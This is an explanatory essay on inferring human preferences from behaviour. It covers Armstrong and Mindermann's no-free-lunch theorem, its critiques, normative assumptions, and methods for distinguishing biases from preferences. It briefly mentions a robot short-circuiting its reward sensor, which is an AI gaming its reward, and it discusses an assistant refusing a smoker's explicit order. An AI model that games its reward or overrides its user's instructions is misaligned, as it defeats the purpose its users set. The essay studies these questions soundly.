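After a thousand mornings, the observer's probability that she likes snoozing is still q. An observer who starts with q = 0.99 will still be 99 per cent sure, but watching her has not helped the observer distinguish her preferences from her competence. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

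### Half of the worst case

An assistant that doesn't know Nadia's reward function can choose a cautious policy, meant to do fairly well whatever she wants, but there is a limit to how well this can work. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved the limit for machines that receive false reward signals, such as a cleaning robot that short-circuits its sensor by standing in the shower and so registers the maximum reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to an assistant that doesn't know how a person's behaviour relates to their preferences.

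The limit concerns *regret*, which is how much less reward the assistant's policy gets than the best possible policy would, according to the person's true reward function. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

To see why, take any reward function R. Call the highest total a policy can earn M and the lowest m, and suppose the assistant's policy earns v. If R is the true reward function, the assistant's regret is M − v. If −R is the true one, the best possible total is −m and the assistant earns −v, so its regret is v − m. Adding the two gives

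(M − v) + (v − m) = M − m

The assistant's choice of v doesn't change the sum of the two regrets, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. If R is chosen to make M − m as large as possible, that gap is the largest regret any policy could have, and the assistant risks at least half of it.

Suppose each of Nadia's two actions is worth between −1 and 1 point, and the assistant decides whether to wake her. If it always lets her sleep, its regret could be 2, because sleeping might be worth −1 and getting up 1. If it tosses a coin, it averages 0 points both in that case and in the opposite one, so its regret is never more than 1. Tossing a coin therefore gives the best protection against the worst case, without using anything the assistant has seen Nadia do.

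The bound covers every reward function, however absurd, so it does not measure how likely an assistant is to do badly. Everitt and colleagues do not find their theorem surprising, because they allowed the reward signal to be wrong in any way, which leaves no connection between the signal and the truth. A referee for NeurIPS 2018 thought that Armstrong and Mindermann had added little to that theorem, and advised them to put more emphasis on their result about simplicity, which was new.

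### Why simple explanations don't help

Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, but scientists predict the next point by preferring a simple curve. This preference, known as Occam's razor, is the usual way around theorems that make learning look impossible. One might expect it to work here too, because it seems contrived to suppose that a person wants the opposite of what they appear to want and fails perfectly at getting it.

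Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of something by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of it. A simplicity prior gives shorter programs a higher probability, and in a standard version each extra bit of length halves the probability.

They then describe three planner–reward pairs that they call degenerate:

- an indifferent planner, which always follows the person's actual policy, with a reward function of zero everywhere;
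- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else;
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

In the alarm example these are the three rows of the table. For a real person they are no more informative, since they only restate the person's behaviour, but they are also very short. Suppose the shortest pair that produces Nadia's complete behaviour takes a million bits to write down. Running its planner on its reward function gives her policy. We can turn that program into a degenerate pair by adding an instruction to follow the resulting policy and set all rewards to zero. If the instruction takes 100 bits, the degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,100 bits, which is within 100 bits of the simplest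 possible explanation.

A similar construction reverses any reward function. Let −p be a planner that changes the sign of the reward function it receives and then runs p. Given −R, it runs p on R, so it produces the same policy as p does given R. The pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ in length only by the few bits needed to change the signs. This applies to every pair, including the one that describes Nadia correctly.

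Both results depend on the programming language. A language could be designed so that the correct pair is a single character and all the others are enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by considering only "reasonable" languages, in which the operations their argument uses are short, and admit that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. The restriction seems fair, because designing a language to favour the correct pair would require already knowing which pair is correct.

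Other ways of measuring simplicity have similar problems. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours a reward of zero everywhere, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy planner. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that using the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy planner in the rest could divide the complexity between planner and reward function in any proportion.

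### The step without a proof

Degenerate pairs are nearly the simplest, but this would do no harm if the correct pair were simpler still. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also conjecture that any *reasonable* pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They say they can't formalise "reasonable" because a formal definition would probably already solve the problem.

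The main argument is that a reasonable pair contains a huge amount of detail about biases. It has to specify how far Nadia falls short of her own goals in every situation, including how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine.

They add that Nadia's behaviour does not contain all of this detail, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. One study they cite found that Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In another, by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers. Any division of Nadia's behaviour into wants and mistakes would therefore depend partly on who made it.

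Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to make this division, without success. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this failure as indicative but not a proof. The NeurIPS referee objected that an early draft assumed the extra complexity without justifying it, and raised the paper's score after reading their explanation.

### Would the same argument condemn physics?

Daniel Kokotajlo objected that this reasoning proves too much. Physicists explain the events of the universe, E, by combining initial conditions with laws that determine what happens next. But one could also suppose that the universe began as an empty void and its only law is "E happens", or that the initial conditions already contain all of E and the laws do nothing. Either theory can use the true laws and conditions to specify E briefly, so it need be only slightly longer than they are. The true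 laws are also complicated and contain information that the events do not, and physicists have not yet found them. If these facts showed that Occam's razor can't find a person's preferences, they would also show that it can't find the laws of physics, which few philosophers of science would accept.

Kokotajlo also described a possibility that Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs leave open. The shortest way to produce Nadia's behaviour may be to run her real planner on her real reward function. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain both, plus an extra instruction. In the example above, the correct pair would take 1,000,000 bits and a degenerate one perhaps 1,000,100. The difference is small next to a million bits, but if each extra bit halves the prior probability, the correct pair is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as probable.

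The correct pair may be very complex and still be the simplest way to produce behaviour that is itself very complex, and none of the arguments for the conjecture rules this out. The pair contains more information than the behaviour, but so does every other way of producing the behaviour, because each also specifies how the behaviour arises. Nobody has searched all the possible programs, in physics or in psychology, to find the shortest.

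Kokotajlo does not think the possibility is likely. He expects that a better science of the brain will find many components instead of one planner and one reward function, and that people will then have to argue about which components an assistant should serve. He claimed that Armstrong and Mindermann had not shown what they said they had.

### What survives the reply

In the discussion that followed, one commenter pointed out that physicists mostly want predictions, and a degenerate theory makes the same predictions as a good one. An assistant needs more than a prediction of Nadia's next snooze. But physicists also need to divide their explanation correctly between laws and initial conditions, because scientists ask what would have happened in other circumstances. Kokotajlo's example was whether anyone would have launched a nuclear weapon if someone had posted the launch codes on the internet.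 If the only law is "E happens", changing the initial conditions makes no difference, so the theory wrongly implies that posting the codes would have been safe.

Rawat and Rust cite a finding that economists can answer some important questions about untried policies even when they can only partly determine people's rewards, beliefs and discount factor. The answers to other such questions, including some about people's welfare, can depend heavily on what the economists assume.

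Another commenter identified a more important difference from physics. Physicists can watch the same laws act on many different conditions, and every falling apple is another test of gravity. A planner acts on reward functions, but Nadia has only one, and nobody can give her another to see what her planner does with it. Reddy and colleagues came close when they told people where to steer, but they had to assume that those people then wanted to go there.

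Armstrong's own reply focused on the information about biases. Under the indifferent and greedy pairs, Nadia never makes a mistake, and under the anti-greedy pair, she makes an equally bad one at every step. A reasonable pair implies a complicated pattern of larger and smaller mistakes. Armstrong compared this to two compressed files, one of which unpacks into a picture and the other into the same picture plus a second, complicated one. The file containing both pictures must be larger unless there is a simple way to work out the second picture from the first.

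Kokotajlo answered that this assumes what it is supposed to prove, and he seems to be right. If the shortest program for Nadia's behaviour already contains her planner and her reward function, a short addition can calculate the best policy for that reward function and compare it with what she does. The second picture would then add almost nothing to the program's length. Armstrong agreed that this might be possible, but replied that nobody has found a simple way to infer biases from behaviour, and that this is evidence against the possibility. This is fairly weak evidence, because nobody has found the shortest program for a person's behaviour either.

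Armstrong's other reply, about reversing the signs, is harder to answer. Kokotajlo objected that any scientific theory can be given two extra changes that cancel out, and that Occam's razor rejects the altered version because it is longer. Armstrong answered that the razor works in other fields, so this one must be different.

In physics, two minus signs that cancel are harmless because they appear together in every prediction. But an assistant separates them, because it keeps the reward function it inferred for Nadia and replaces her planner with a better one. If it has adopted (−p, −R), it discards the minus sign on the planner, keeps the one on the reward function, and tries to bring about the opposite of what she wants.

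The correct pair of reward and planner can be longer to describe than a wrong one. Suppose Nadia wants to walk as little as possible. In the correct pair, the reward is minus the distance walked, and the planner picks the route with the highest reward. Reversing both gives a pair in which the reward is the distance walked and the planner picks the route with the lowest reward. If "highest" and "lowest" take equally long to write, the reversed pair is shorter by one minus sign. An observer who relied on simplicity alone would conclude that Nadia wants to walk as far as possible but always picks the route that involves the least walking.

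Kokotajlo's reply therefore succeeds against the claim that the correct pair must be more complex than the degenerate ones, which is still a conjecture. It does not show that an observer could use Occam's razor to learn what someone wants, since an arbitrary choice of notation could decide between a reward function and its opposite. Some researchers doubt the razor more generally. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) finds no serious basis for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and attributes the case for simplicity in machine learning to practical concerns such as computing costs.

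People seem to use something like the razor when they judge one another. Kokotajlo gives the example of someone who claims to care about the poor but gives little, and does so conspicuously and to ineffective charities. Many observers would accept that this person wants others to think they care, which is a simpler explanation than that they do care and have a separate excuse for each lapse. But those observers assume that the person is reasonably good at getting what they want, and don't consider that the person might hate being admired and keep failing to avoid it.

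### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call such a starting point a *normative assumption*. It concerns what counts as a mistake or a plausible preference, and observation cannot supply it. In *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, Armstrong defines it as anything that distinguishes between pairs compatible with the same policy, such as a prior over the pairs, a rule that people plan perfectly, or a method that uses other information about the person.

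Every method in the earlier sections relies on at least one assumption about how behaviour relates to preferences. An observer who uses softmax assumes that the action Nadia takes most often is the one she prefers. Evans and colleagues assumed that an agent really prefers the larger total reward before discounting. Shah and colleagues assumed either that people plan fairly well or that the observer already knows what they want in some tasks. These assumptions may be sensible, but more data of the same kind would not show whether they are true.

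A normative assumption can be much simpler than the preferences it helps to find. Armstrong describes a short program that reads an agent's code and looks for two components. One takes the agent's history and returns a number, and the other uses these numbers to choose actions. If it finds both, it outputs the first as the reward function, which may be far longer than the program. No program could recognise these components in every possible agent, and this one would find nothing in a human brain. Armstrong hopes that a more complicated version could use knowledge about how people work.

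Looking inside an agent can help tell apart explanations that fit its actions equally well. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only with one particular pair of cards, which he is unlikely to have, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, so they compare hands and the winner takes the money. She may want to win and believe, given the odds, that Bob doesn't have the cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he does have them. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites.

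If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether she calculates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when that chance is high or low. That would settle the question, provided that a variable labelled "probability of winning" represents what its name suggests. With a human Alice, the observer would first have to work out what her brain activity represents.

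Armstrong and Mindermann's three degenerate pairs are easy to exclude. Armstrong remarked in the exchange with Kokotajlo that two bits of information would be enough. But other pairs that are almost as bad would take their place, and excluding them one by one would eventually mean specifying the correct pair by hand. A more practical hope is that a few examples will provide most of the information needed. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, imagines giving an algorithm a few labelled cases, such as a choice that people agree is biased, and general hints, such as that people often fail to think of options they have never seen.

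If the algorithm learns from the examples what people mean by a preference, it can then make use of psychology papers, novels and encyclopedias. Without the examples, those texts are only more human behaviour for it to explain. For instance, a politician's promise is evidence of what the politician wants only to someone who can tell whether it is sincere. The same applies when Nadia says she wishes she got up earlier.

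A few labelled examples may not be enough to teach an algorithm to tell biases from preferences. Armstrong suggests that the brain uses much of the same machinery for both, as when disgust contributes to moral views about purity. Some biases may therefore resemble preferences more closely than they resemble other biases. In that case, the algorithm would correctly judge cases like its examples but make large mistakes elsewhere, and each correction would improve its judgement only a little beyond the labelled cases.

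### How people read one another

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to human observers too, yet people constantly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and their judgements often agree. The researchers conclude that people must share normative assumptions. Armstrong thinks people read others partly by projecting their own beliefs and preferences onto them. They do this so easily that the division between wants and mistakes seems obvious, just as recognising a face seems simple until someone tries to program it.

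People may acquire some of these assumptions from those around them. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats rationality as a social norm that people learn, rather than as a basic mechanism of the mind. This would help explain why people tend to agree about what is rational within a culture but sometimes disagree across cultures. Such learning is consistent with the theorem, because a child whose parents say "that was silly" gets more information than someone who only watches behaviour. But the child still needs some way of understanding what the parents mean.

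The assumptions can be hard to notice because they are so widely shared. Stuart Russell questioned the practical importance of the theorem by pointing to a game that world chess champion Garry Kasparov won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. He argued that it would be ridiculous to suppose that Kasparov was trying to lose and won by mistake. In *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*, Armstrong agrees, but recalls playing chess against his young daughter. He was sometimes trying to lose, to encourage her, and sometimes won because she missed the opening he had left. Telling the two cases apart requires knowledge about prize money, reputations and children, which an observer who saw only the moves would not have.

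Language models have learned much of this knowledge from text. Armstrong told GPT-3, an early model, that Kasparov had made a weak move against Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. The reply was that he definitely did. When the opponent was Kasparov's young daughter, the reply was that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game. Armstrong concludes that language models can supply the missing assumptions, as long as they use words such as "flourishing" with the same meaning as we do and extend them to new situations as we would.

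The assumptions also depend on how a company trains its model. One reader got the same sensible answers from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback, but a wide range of unhelpful ones from the original version.

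## Which evidence can tell a bias from a preference

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to an observer who assumes nothing about how a person plans. But if Nadia discounts hyperbolically, even an observer who knows exactly how she plans, including the size of her bias, may never learn what she wants by watching her.

### More of the same behaviour

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can join a gym (−1 point), then exercise (−16) and then enjoy the benefits (+30). With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, while going home is worth 0. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. A naive agent joins but never exercises, and a sophisticated agent doesn't join. A third type, which Skalse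 and Abate call *resolute*, joins and exercises because it keeps to its initial ranking.

The proofs assume an observer who knows the agent's type, discounting and noise level, and has unlimited data from one environment. For naive and sophisticated agents with softmax noise, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when, in each state, switching from one to the other changes the value of every action by the same amount. Softmax choices depend only on the differences between those values, so the observer can't detect the switch. With exponential discounting, the switch is ordinary potential shaping, which never changes the best policy for an agent with that discount rate, but with hyperbolic discounting it can change which option has the higher total reward.

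Suppose snoozing gives Nadia an immediate reward, while getting up gives her a calm morning two units of time later. With k = 1, she divides the later reward by 3. The table shows two reward functions that explain her behaviour equally well.

| Reward function | Snoozing | Calm morning | Calm morning, discounted | Advantage of snoozing at the alarm | Higher total before discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
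| First | 4 | 9 | 3 | 1 | Getting up |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Snoozing |

With α = 2.2, she snoozes on nine mornings out of ten under both reward functions. Under the first, she keeps giving in to temptation, while under the second she doesn't value calm mornings and may as well stay in bed. The observer therefore can't tell whether to wake her, even with a perfect description of her bias.

Many other reward functions fit too. Whatever a calm morning is worth, the observer can match her behaviour by making snoozing worth 1 point more than a third of that. Getting up then has the higher total if a calm morning is worth more than 1.5 points, but the observer cannot tell whether it is, however many identical mornings they see.

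Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment that ends within a fixed number of steps. In these environments, for any true reward function, some other reward function produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The proof requires only that the two ways of discounting give different weights to a reward one step away. It excludes environments that never end, because hyperbolically discounted totals can then be infinite (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit).

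The proofs allow a reward function to assign any number to any step, but an observer with outside knowledge can rule out some of these functions. For example, someone who knows that Nadia hates rushing can rule out the second reward function. Evans and colleagues similarly narrowed the possibilities by assuming that a restaurant gives the same reward whichever route the agent takes to it.

### Watching in different environments

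Changing the delay would distinguish between the two explanations. If the calm morning came three units later instead of two, its discounted value would fall from 3 to 2.25 under the first reward function, and Nadia would snooze on 98 per cent of mornings. Under the second, she would still snooze on 90 per cent.

Each new set of observations may take a lot of effort to collect, so it helps to choose the environments well. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an algorithm for choosing them. Given a list of environments with the same reward function but different transition functions, the algorithm first collects observations of the person in each one in turn. It then estimates how much small changes in the reward function would alter the person's behaviour in each environment, and chooses the environment likely to reveal the most about the parts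 of the reward function that are still uncertain.

In a test with 100 random mazes, a version of the algorithm that skipped the first phase learned as much from 20 demonstrations as an observer who took the mazes in turn learned from 100. It often chose mazes whose goals were all out of reach. The simulated person wandered around these at random, which showed that no square within reach was worth more than any other. In another test, after 100 demonstrations in varied environments, the algorithm's loss in the worst of 1,000 new environments averaged 0.136, compared with 0.244 for an observer who had watched 100 demonstrations in a single environment.

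All this assumes that the person plans correctly, apart from softmax noise of a known strength, and does not discount. An appendix relaxes this slightly by letting the person act as though they had a slightly different reward function, provided it is the same one in every environment. The bound on the observer's loss then includes an extra term, proportional to how far the person falls short of their own best policy in the worst environment. More demonstrations never remove this term, because an observer watching someone who is consistently mistaken about their goal will learn the mistaken goal very accurately.

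Nadia's discounting doesn't meet even this weaker condition. Under the first reward function, moving the calm morning from two units away to three lowers its value by 0.75, and moving it to four lowers it by another 0.45. A planner who doesn't discount but dislikes every unit of waiting equally would show two equal drops. The bound therefore doesn't cover her, but an observer who checks the model's fit could notice that something is wrong with it.

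However, the warning may be hard to detect. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.6 and different rewards would show exactly the same two drops. The two would differ only when the calm morning moved to five units away, where the exponential discounter's drop would be 0.27 and Nadia's would be 0.30. Detecting that difference in noisy choices would take a great many mornings.

### Changing the outcomes

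An observer can also interfere with the results of a person's choices. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who chooses repeatedly among options with unknown success rates, such as restaurants whose meals are sometimes good and sometimes bad. Before each choice, the user draws a plausible success rate for each option from their current beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw, a rule known as *Thompson sampling*. The observer sees which restaurant the user picks but not how good the meal is.

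In the simplest case, the user perceives a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. An option with a true success rate of μ then seems to have a success rate of

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose Nadia notices only half of her good meals and never mistakes a bad meal for a good one, so u = 0.5 and v = 0. A restaurant that is good on 80 per cent of days will seem good on 40 per cent, and one that is good on 60 per cent will seem good on 30 per cent. She would make the same choices with the same probabilities if she perceived every meal correctly and the restaurants really were good on 40 and 30 per cent of days. Biechy and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of choices. In their simulations, classifiers given up to 800 choices identified the biased users no better than chance.

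This bias does Nadia little harm, because it leaves the restaurants in the right order. But if u is smaller than v, it reverses their order. A person who settles on the worst restaurant in one town then looks exactly like a person who has found the best restaurant in another. An observer who also saw the meals could tell the two people apart.

Biechy and colleagues also model confirmation bias. The more certain a user with this bias is that an option is good, the more likely they are to perceive its failure as a success, so they may stay with an inferior option forever. In a simulation with four options, such users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased users after 1,000 choices. Nobody has yet proved whether an observer could detect this bias from the choices alone.

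An observer who can make an option fail on purpose can detect confirmation bias if the bias is strong enough. An unbiased user lowers their opinion of the option and switches to another, while a user with strong confirmation bias hardly notices the failures and keeps choosing it. In the simulations, 16 failures in a row were enough to classify about 95 per cent of users correctly when the observer could also force them to keep choosing the option. When users chose freely, reaching that accuracy took 27 rounds, but unbiased users experienced 40 per cent fewer failures.

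The same test can fail to detect the simpler bias. The Nadia who overlooks half of her good meals still recognises every bad one, as does the unbiased Nadia in the other town, so forced failures affect both in the same way and don't help an observer tell them apart. The observer therefore has to know what kind of bias to look for before choosing an intervention.

The test also requires the observer to know what the user believed at the start. If Nadia has had 200 good meals at a restaurant, she is right to keep going there after 16 bad ones, but an observer who didn't know about the good meals could wrongly conclude that she is biased. Biechy and colleagues have not tested their method on people. They warn that 16 consecutive failures would be too disruptive in practice, and argue that researchers should never fabricate outcomes and should test only people who have consented, in situations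 where little is at stake.

### Demonstrators with different faults

An observer can assume a limit on how much each person's bias harms them, without identifying the bias. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the observer has demonstrations from several imperfect people who share a reward function. The observer sets a maximum for how far each person's behaviour could fall short of the best possible, then keeps every reward function that respects all of these limits. This gives a *feasible reward set* instead of a single estimate, and the observer doesn't have to specify whether someone's mistakes come from temptation, ignorance or haste.

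Let s be the reward for snoozing and g the reward for getting up. Suppose, as Kim and colleagues do, that rewards are never negative and add up to 1. If getting up is better, Nadia loses 0.9 × (g − s) on average by snoozing on nine mornings out of ten. If the observer declares that she falls short by at most 0.5, getting up could be better by up to 0.56, or worse by any amount. Now add a colleague who gets up on nine mornings out of ten, and suppose the observer declares that he falls short by at most 0.05. Snoozing can now be better by at most 0.06, so most of the remaining possibilities favour getting up.

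If the observer swapped the two limits, most of the possibilities would favour snoozing, so the choice of limits determines who is judged to be making the mistake. The colleague may also need less sleep than Nadia, in which case the two do not share a reward function and the method does not apply.

The set can only shrink as more people join. Kim and colleagues prove that it can converge on the right reward functions even if everyone is far from optimal, provided their combined strengths cover enough of the task. They tested this on a grid with 20 shortcuts. Each simulated demonstrator knew about one shortcut and otherwise took the best route without shortcuts. The error was how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred reward function. It fell from 0.389 to 0.043 as the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20. For maximum-entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to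 0.550, because the method learned from routes that mostly ignored the shortcuts.

In a second experiment, each of five demonstrators could use only one of five arithmetic tools. A language model trained with the feasible-set method ranked the correct solution above a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. The average for maximum-entropy IRL was 32 per cent.

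These groups were ideal for the method because each person was ignorant of something different. If all 20 people had missed the same shortcut, watching more than one of them would have added nothing. Temptation is probably closer to this second case, since many people have the same trouble getting up.

A feasible set may also contain useless reward functions. For example, one that rewards every action equally respects any limit. Kim and colleagues suggest choosing the reward function that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be bad, such as acting at random. This is reasonable when the demonstrators are clearly better than chance. But if Nadia is the only demonstrator, the rule assigns all the reward to snoozing, because she snoozes more often than someone who decides by tossing a coin.

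### Known goals and stated regrets

Shah and colleagues' known-rewards algorithm used tasks in which the observer already knew what the agent wanted. People don't need insight into their own biases for this approach to work, but they must adopt the goal they are given. The observer would mistake any other goal for an error, as with the tennis servers who might enjoy hitting aces. An experimenter can choose which buoy Nadia should steer towards but not how much she enjoys sleep, so a task that measures her weakness for snoozing is much harder to build.

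Known goals can also show which model of a person is better for inferring what they want. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) gives an example with nine observations and two models. The first model makes the observed choices four times as probable as the second does. But when an observer uses the models to infer goals from those choices, the first gives the nine true goals a joint probability of 0.125, and the second gives them 0.148. A researcher who didn't know the goals would have wrongly chosen the first model because it predicts the choices better.

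Nadia could also say at nine o'clock that she regrets snoozing. Suppose the observer thinks she is equally likely to prefer getting up or sleeping in. If she prefers getting up, she has an 80 per cent chance of expressing regret. If she prefers sleeping in, she still has a 40 per cent chance, because the pleasure is over by then and people who arrive late are expected to apologise. Her statement raises the probability that she prefers getting up from 50 to 67 per cent.

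Ten such statements would raise the probability to more than 99.9 per cent if they were independent, but if Nadia apologises out of habit, the other nine add almost nothing to the first. Regret may also concern bad luck rather than a bad choice. Someone who takes a sensible shortcut and finds the gate locked may wish they had gone the other way, although they would be right to try the shortcut again. To treat regret as evidence of a bias, the observer has to assume that Nadia is sincere and that she can separate the quality of her decision from its outcome.

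### Choosing what to choose from

People can reveal a temptation without talking about it, by arranging to avoid it. Milli analyses a model by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer in which a person first chooses a menu and later chooses an item from it. Each item has a value c, which is what it is worth to the person when they commit to it in advance, and a temptation t. At the table, the person takes the item with the highest c + t. Beforehand, they value a menu A at

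U(A) = max(c + t) − max(t)

where each maximum is over the items on the menu.

Suppose a salad has c = 5 and t = 0 for Nadia, and a cake has c = 2 and t = 4. If a restaurant serves both, she compares 5 with 6 and eats the cake. In advance, that restaurant is worth 6 − 4 = 2 to her, while one that serves only salad is worth 5, so she goes to the salad-only restaurant. Someone who simply likes cake, with c = 6 and t = 0, would also choose the cake at the table. But this person would value the restaurant that serves both at 6 and the salad-only one at 5, and so would go to the one that serves both.

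Milli proves that no algorithm can recover people's preferences over menus from the items they choose from them, since two people can make all the same choices but rank the items in opposite orders beforehand. An algorithm can recover these preferences by asking people to compare menus. With n items, the number of comparisons it needs grows as n² log n, or as n log n if an approximate answer is good enough. The sophisticated agent's detour around the donut shop in Evans and colleagues' experiment was also evidence about menus, because the agent chose a menu without the donut.

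Avoiding a temptation doesn't prove that the person would have given in. If the cake's temptation were only 2, Nadia would choose the salad at the table, because the salad would score 5 and the cake 4. But resisting the cake takes effort, so the restaurant that serves both would be worth only 5 − 2 = 3 to her, and she would still prefer the one without cake.

The method depends on people understanding their own weaknesses. If Nadia were naive, she would expect to choose the salad without difficulty, so the two restaurants would seem equally good to her and the observer would miss the temptation. Asking her to choose between a restaurant that serves only salad and one that serves only cake would still show which food she prefers in advance. The choice should also have real consequences, since it is easy to tick "salad" on a questionnaire. The restaurants should differ only in their menus.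 Milli's own example uses two branches of the same chain, one without dessert, so that the diner can't be choosing the nicer room.

### "Don't show me this"

Comparing menus would be impractical for a social network, which mostly has records of what its users clicked, liked and shared. Milli proposes using one rare but explicit signal to interpret the rest. When a user selects "don't show me this", the model treats it as strong evidence that the user doesn't value the post. It then learns how clicks, likes and other behaviour relate to value, without assuming that any of them is a rational choice.

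For example, suppose users clicked on 30 per cent of the posts they later dismissed, but on only 20 per cent of posts overall. A click would be slight evidence that a user does not value a post, provided that dismissed posts are typical of posts people don't value. Milli applied the approach to millions of Twitter users but had no record of what they valued, and so used a qualitative evaluation to judge how well the results captured it.

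The approach requires honesty and insight only when someone presses the button. People who know that a system is learning from them may still press it strategically, for example by dismissing a post they enjoyed in order to see fewer like it. Milli studied a related problem, in which people act to teach a system what they want instead of acting to get it. She proved that a system that assumes people are pursuing their goals is more robust to being wrong than one that assumes they are teaching.

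Temptation is harder to deal with, because people may be least able to dismiss the posts they most regret reading. If Nadia stays up until one in the morning watching videos and never presses the button, the model could infer that she values them.

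## Whether an inconsistent person has one set of preferences

The methods in the earlier sections all try to infer one reward function from a person's behaviour. If the person doesn't have one, more evidence will not reveal it. Suppose Fred, the smoker who keeps trying to quit, tells an assistant one morning to stop ordering cigarettes for him, then at ten that evening tells it to order a pack. The assistant has to decide which instruction to follow.

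Fred may have a single reward function even though he changed his mind. The inconsistent agents that Evans and colleagues modelled abandon their plans because of hyperbolic discounting, but each has the same reward function throughout.

### The smoker who wants to quit

On one reading, Fred prefers not to smoke, and each cigarette is a mistake. The best argument for this is that he resolves to quit when he is calm and thinking about the next twenty years, but lights a cigarette when he is craving one and thinking about the next ten minutes. People tend to choose better when they have had time to think, so his resolution is better evidence of what he values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends modelling people as making sensible use of limited thinking power, and giving more weight to decisions they have thought about for longer.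 On this reading, the assistant should refuse the evening order, however often Fred has smoked before.

The other reading is that Fred wants to smoke and also wants to quit. He endorses only one of these wishes, but that is a separate fact about him and doesn't make the other wish an error. The best argument for this reading is that it leaves nothing out. The cigarette relieves a real craving, and an observer who dismissed the craving as a mistake could easily overlook how miserable Fred will be that evening without it.

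People can also endorse the wrong wish. Suppose a woman grew up in a family that considered novels a waste of time. She reads one every night and resolves every morning to stop. Many people would say that her mistake is resolving to stop. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that oppressive social norms can shape people's preferences against their own interests.

The second reading seems to describe Fred better, since even under the first we need his endorsement, or something like it, to decide which wish is the mistake. But it doesn't settle what the assistant should do at ten in the evening. Someone who accepts it could still act on the endorsed wish, and would then refuse the order too.

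### Three subagents and no ranking

Fred's two wishes might still fit into one ranking that weighs pleasure against health. Some agents have no such ranking. *Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models* (orthonormal, 2017) describes an agent made of three subagents, each with its own ranking of the possible outcomes. If at least two of them put the same option first, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it picks one at random.

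Suppose Fred works this way, and that he can smoke a cigarette from an open packet, buy nicotine gum or have nothing.

| Subagent | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | Cigarette | Gum | Nothing |
| Health | Gum, which helps him quit | Nothing | Cigarette |
| Thrift | Nothing | Cigarette, already paid for | Gum |

Fred chooses a cigarette over gum by two votes to one. By the same margin, he chooses gum over having neither, and having neither over a cigarette. No reward function can represent these choices, because the cigarette would have to be worth more than the gum, the gum more than having neither, and having neither more than the cigarette.

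If an observer assumes softmax noise, the best fit gives all three options the same value, so each choice should be a coin toss. But if Fred faces each pair ten times, he will choose the same way every time. Fair coins would produce those choices about once in a billion attempts.

The observer could instead treat one of the three choices as a mistake and reverse it. Reversing the choice of a cigarette over gum gives the health subagent's ranking, which is gum, nothing, cigarette. Reversing one of the other two choices gives the craving subagent's ranking, and reversing the other gives the thrift subagent's. Correcting Fred's "mistake" therefore means adopting one subagent's ranking as his, and his choices don't show which one to adopt.

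A reward function could still fit the person's choices if the value it gave gum depended on whether the alternative was a cigarette or nothing. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a reward function with enough such exceptions can fit any behaviour, and the assistant could not use it to decide what to buy.

orthonormal proposes a modest test for any method of learning values. If all three subagents prefer one outcome to another, the method should not bring about the worse one when the better one is available. Suppose Fred could also buy a stale cigarette that costs more and does more harm than the one in his packet. All three subagents prefer the ordinary cigarette. Yet if Fred has all four options, no option gets two first places, so he chooses at random and takes the stale cigarette a quarter of the time. An assistant that imitated him would fail the test. An assistant that watched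 him choose between pairs could not reliably apply it, because he chooses the same way whether the vote is 3–0 or 2–1.

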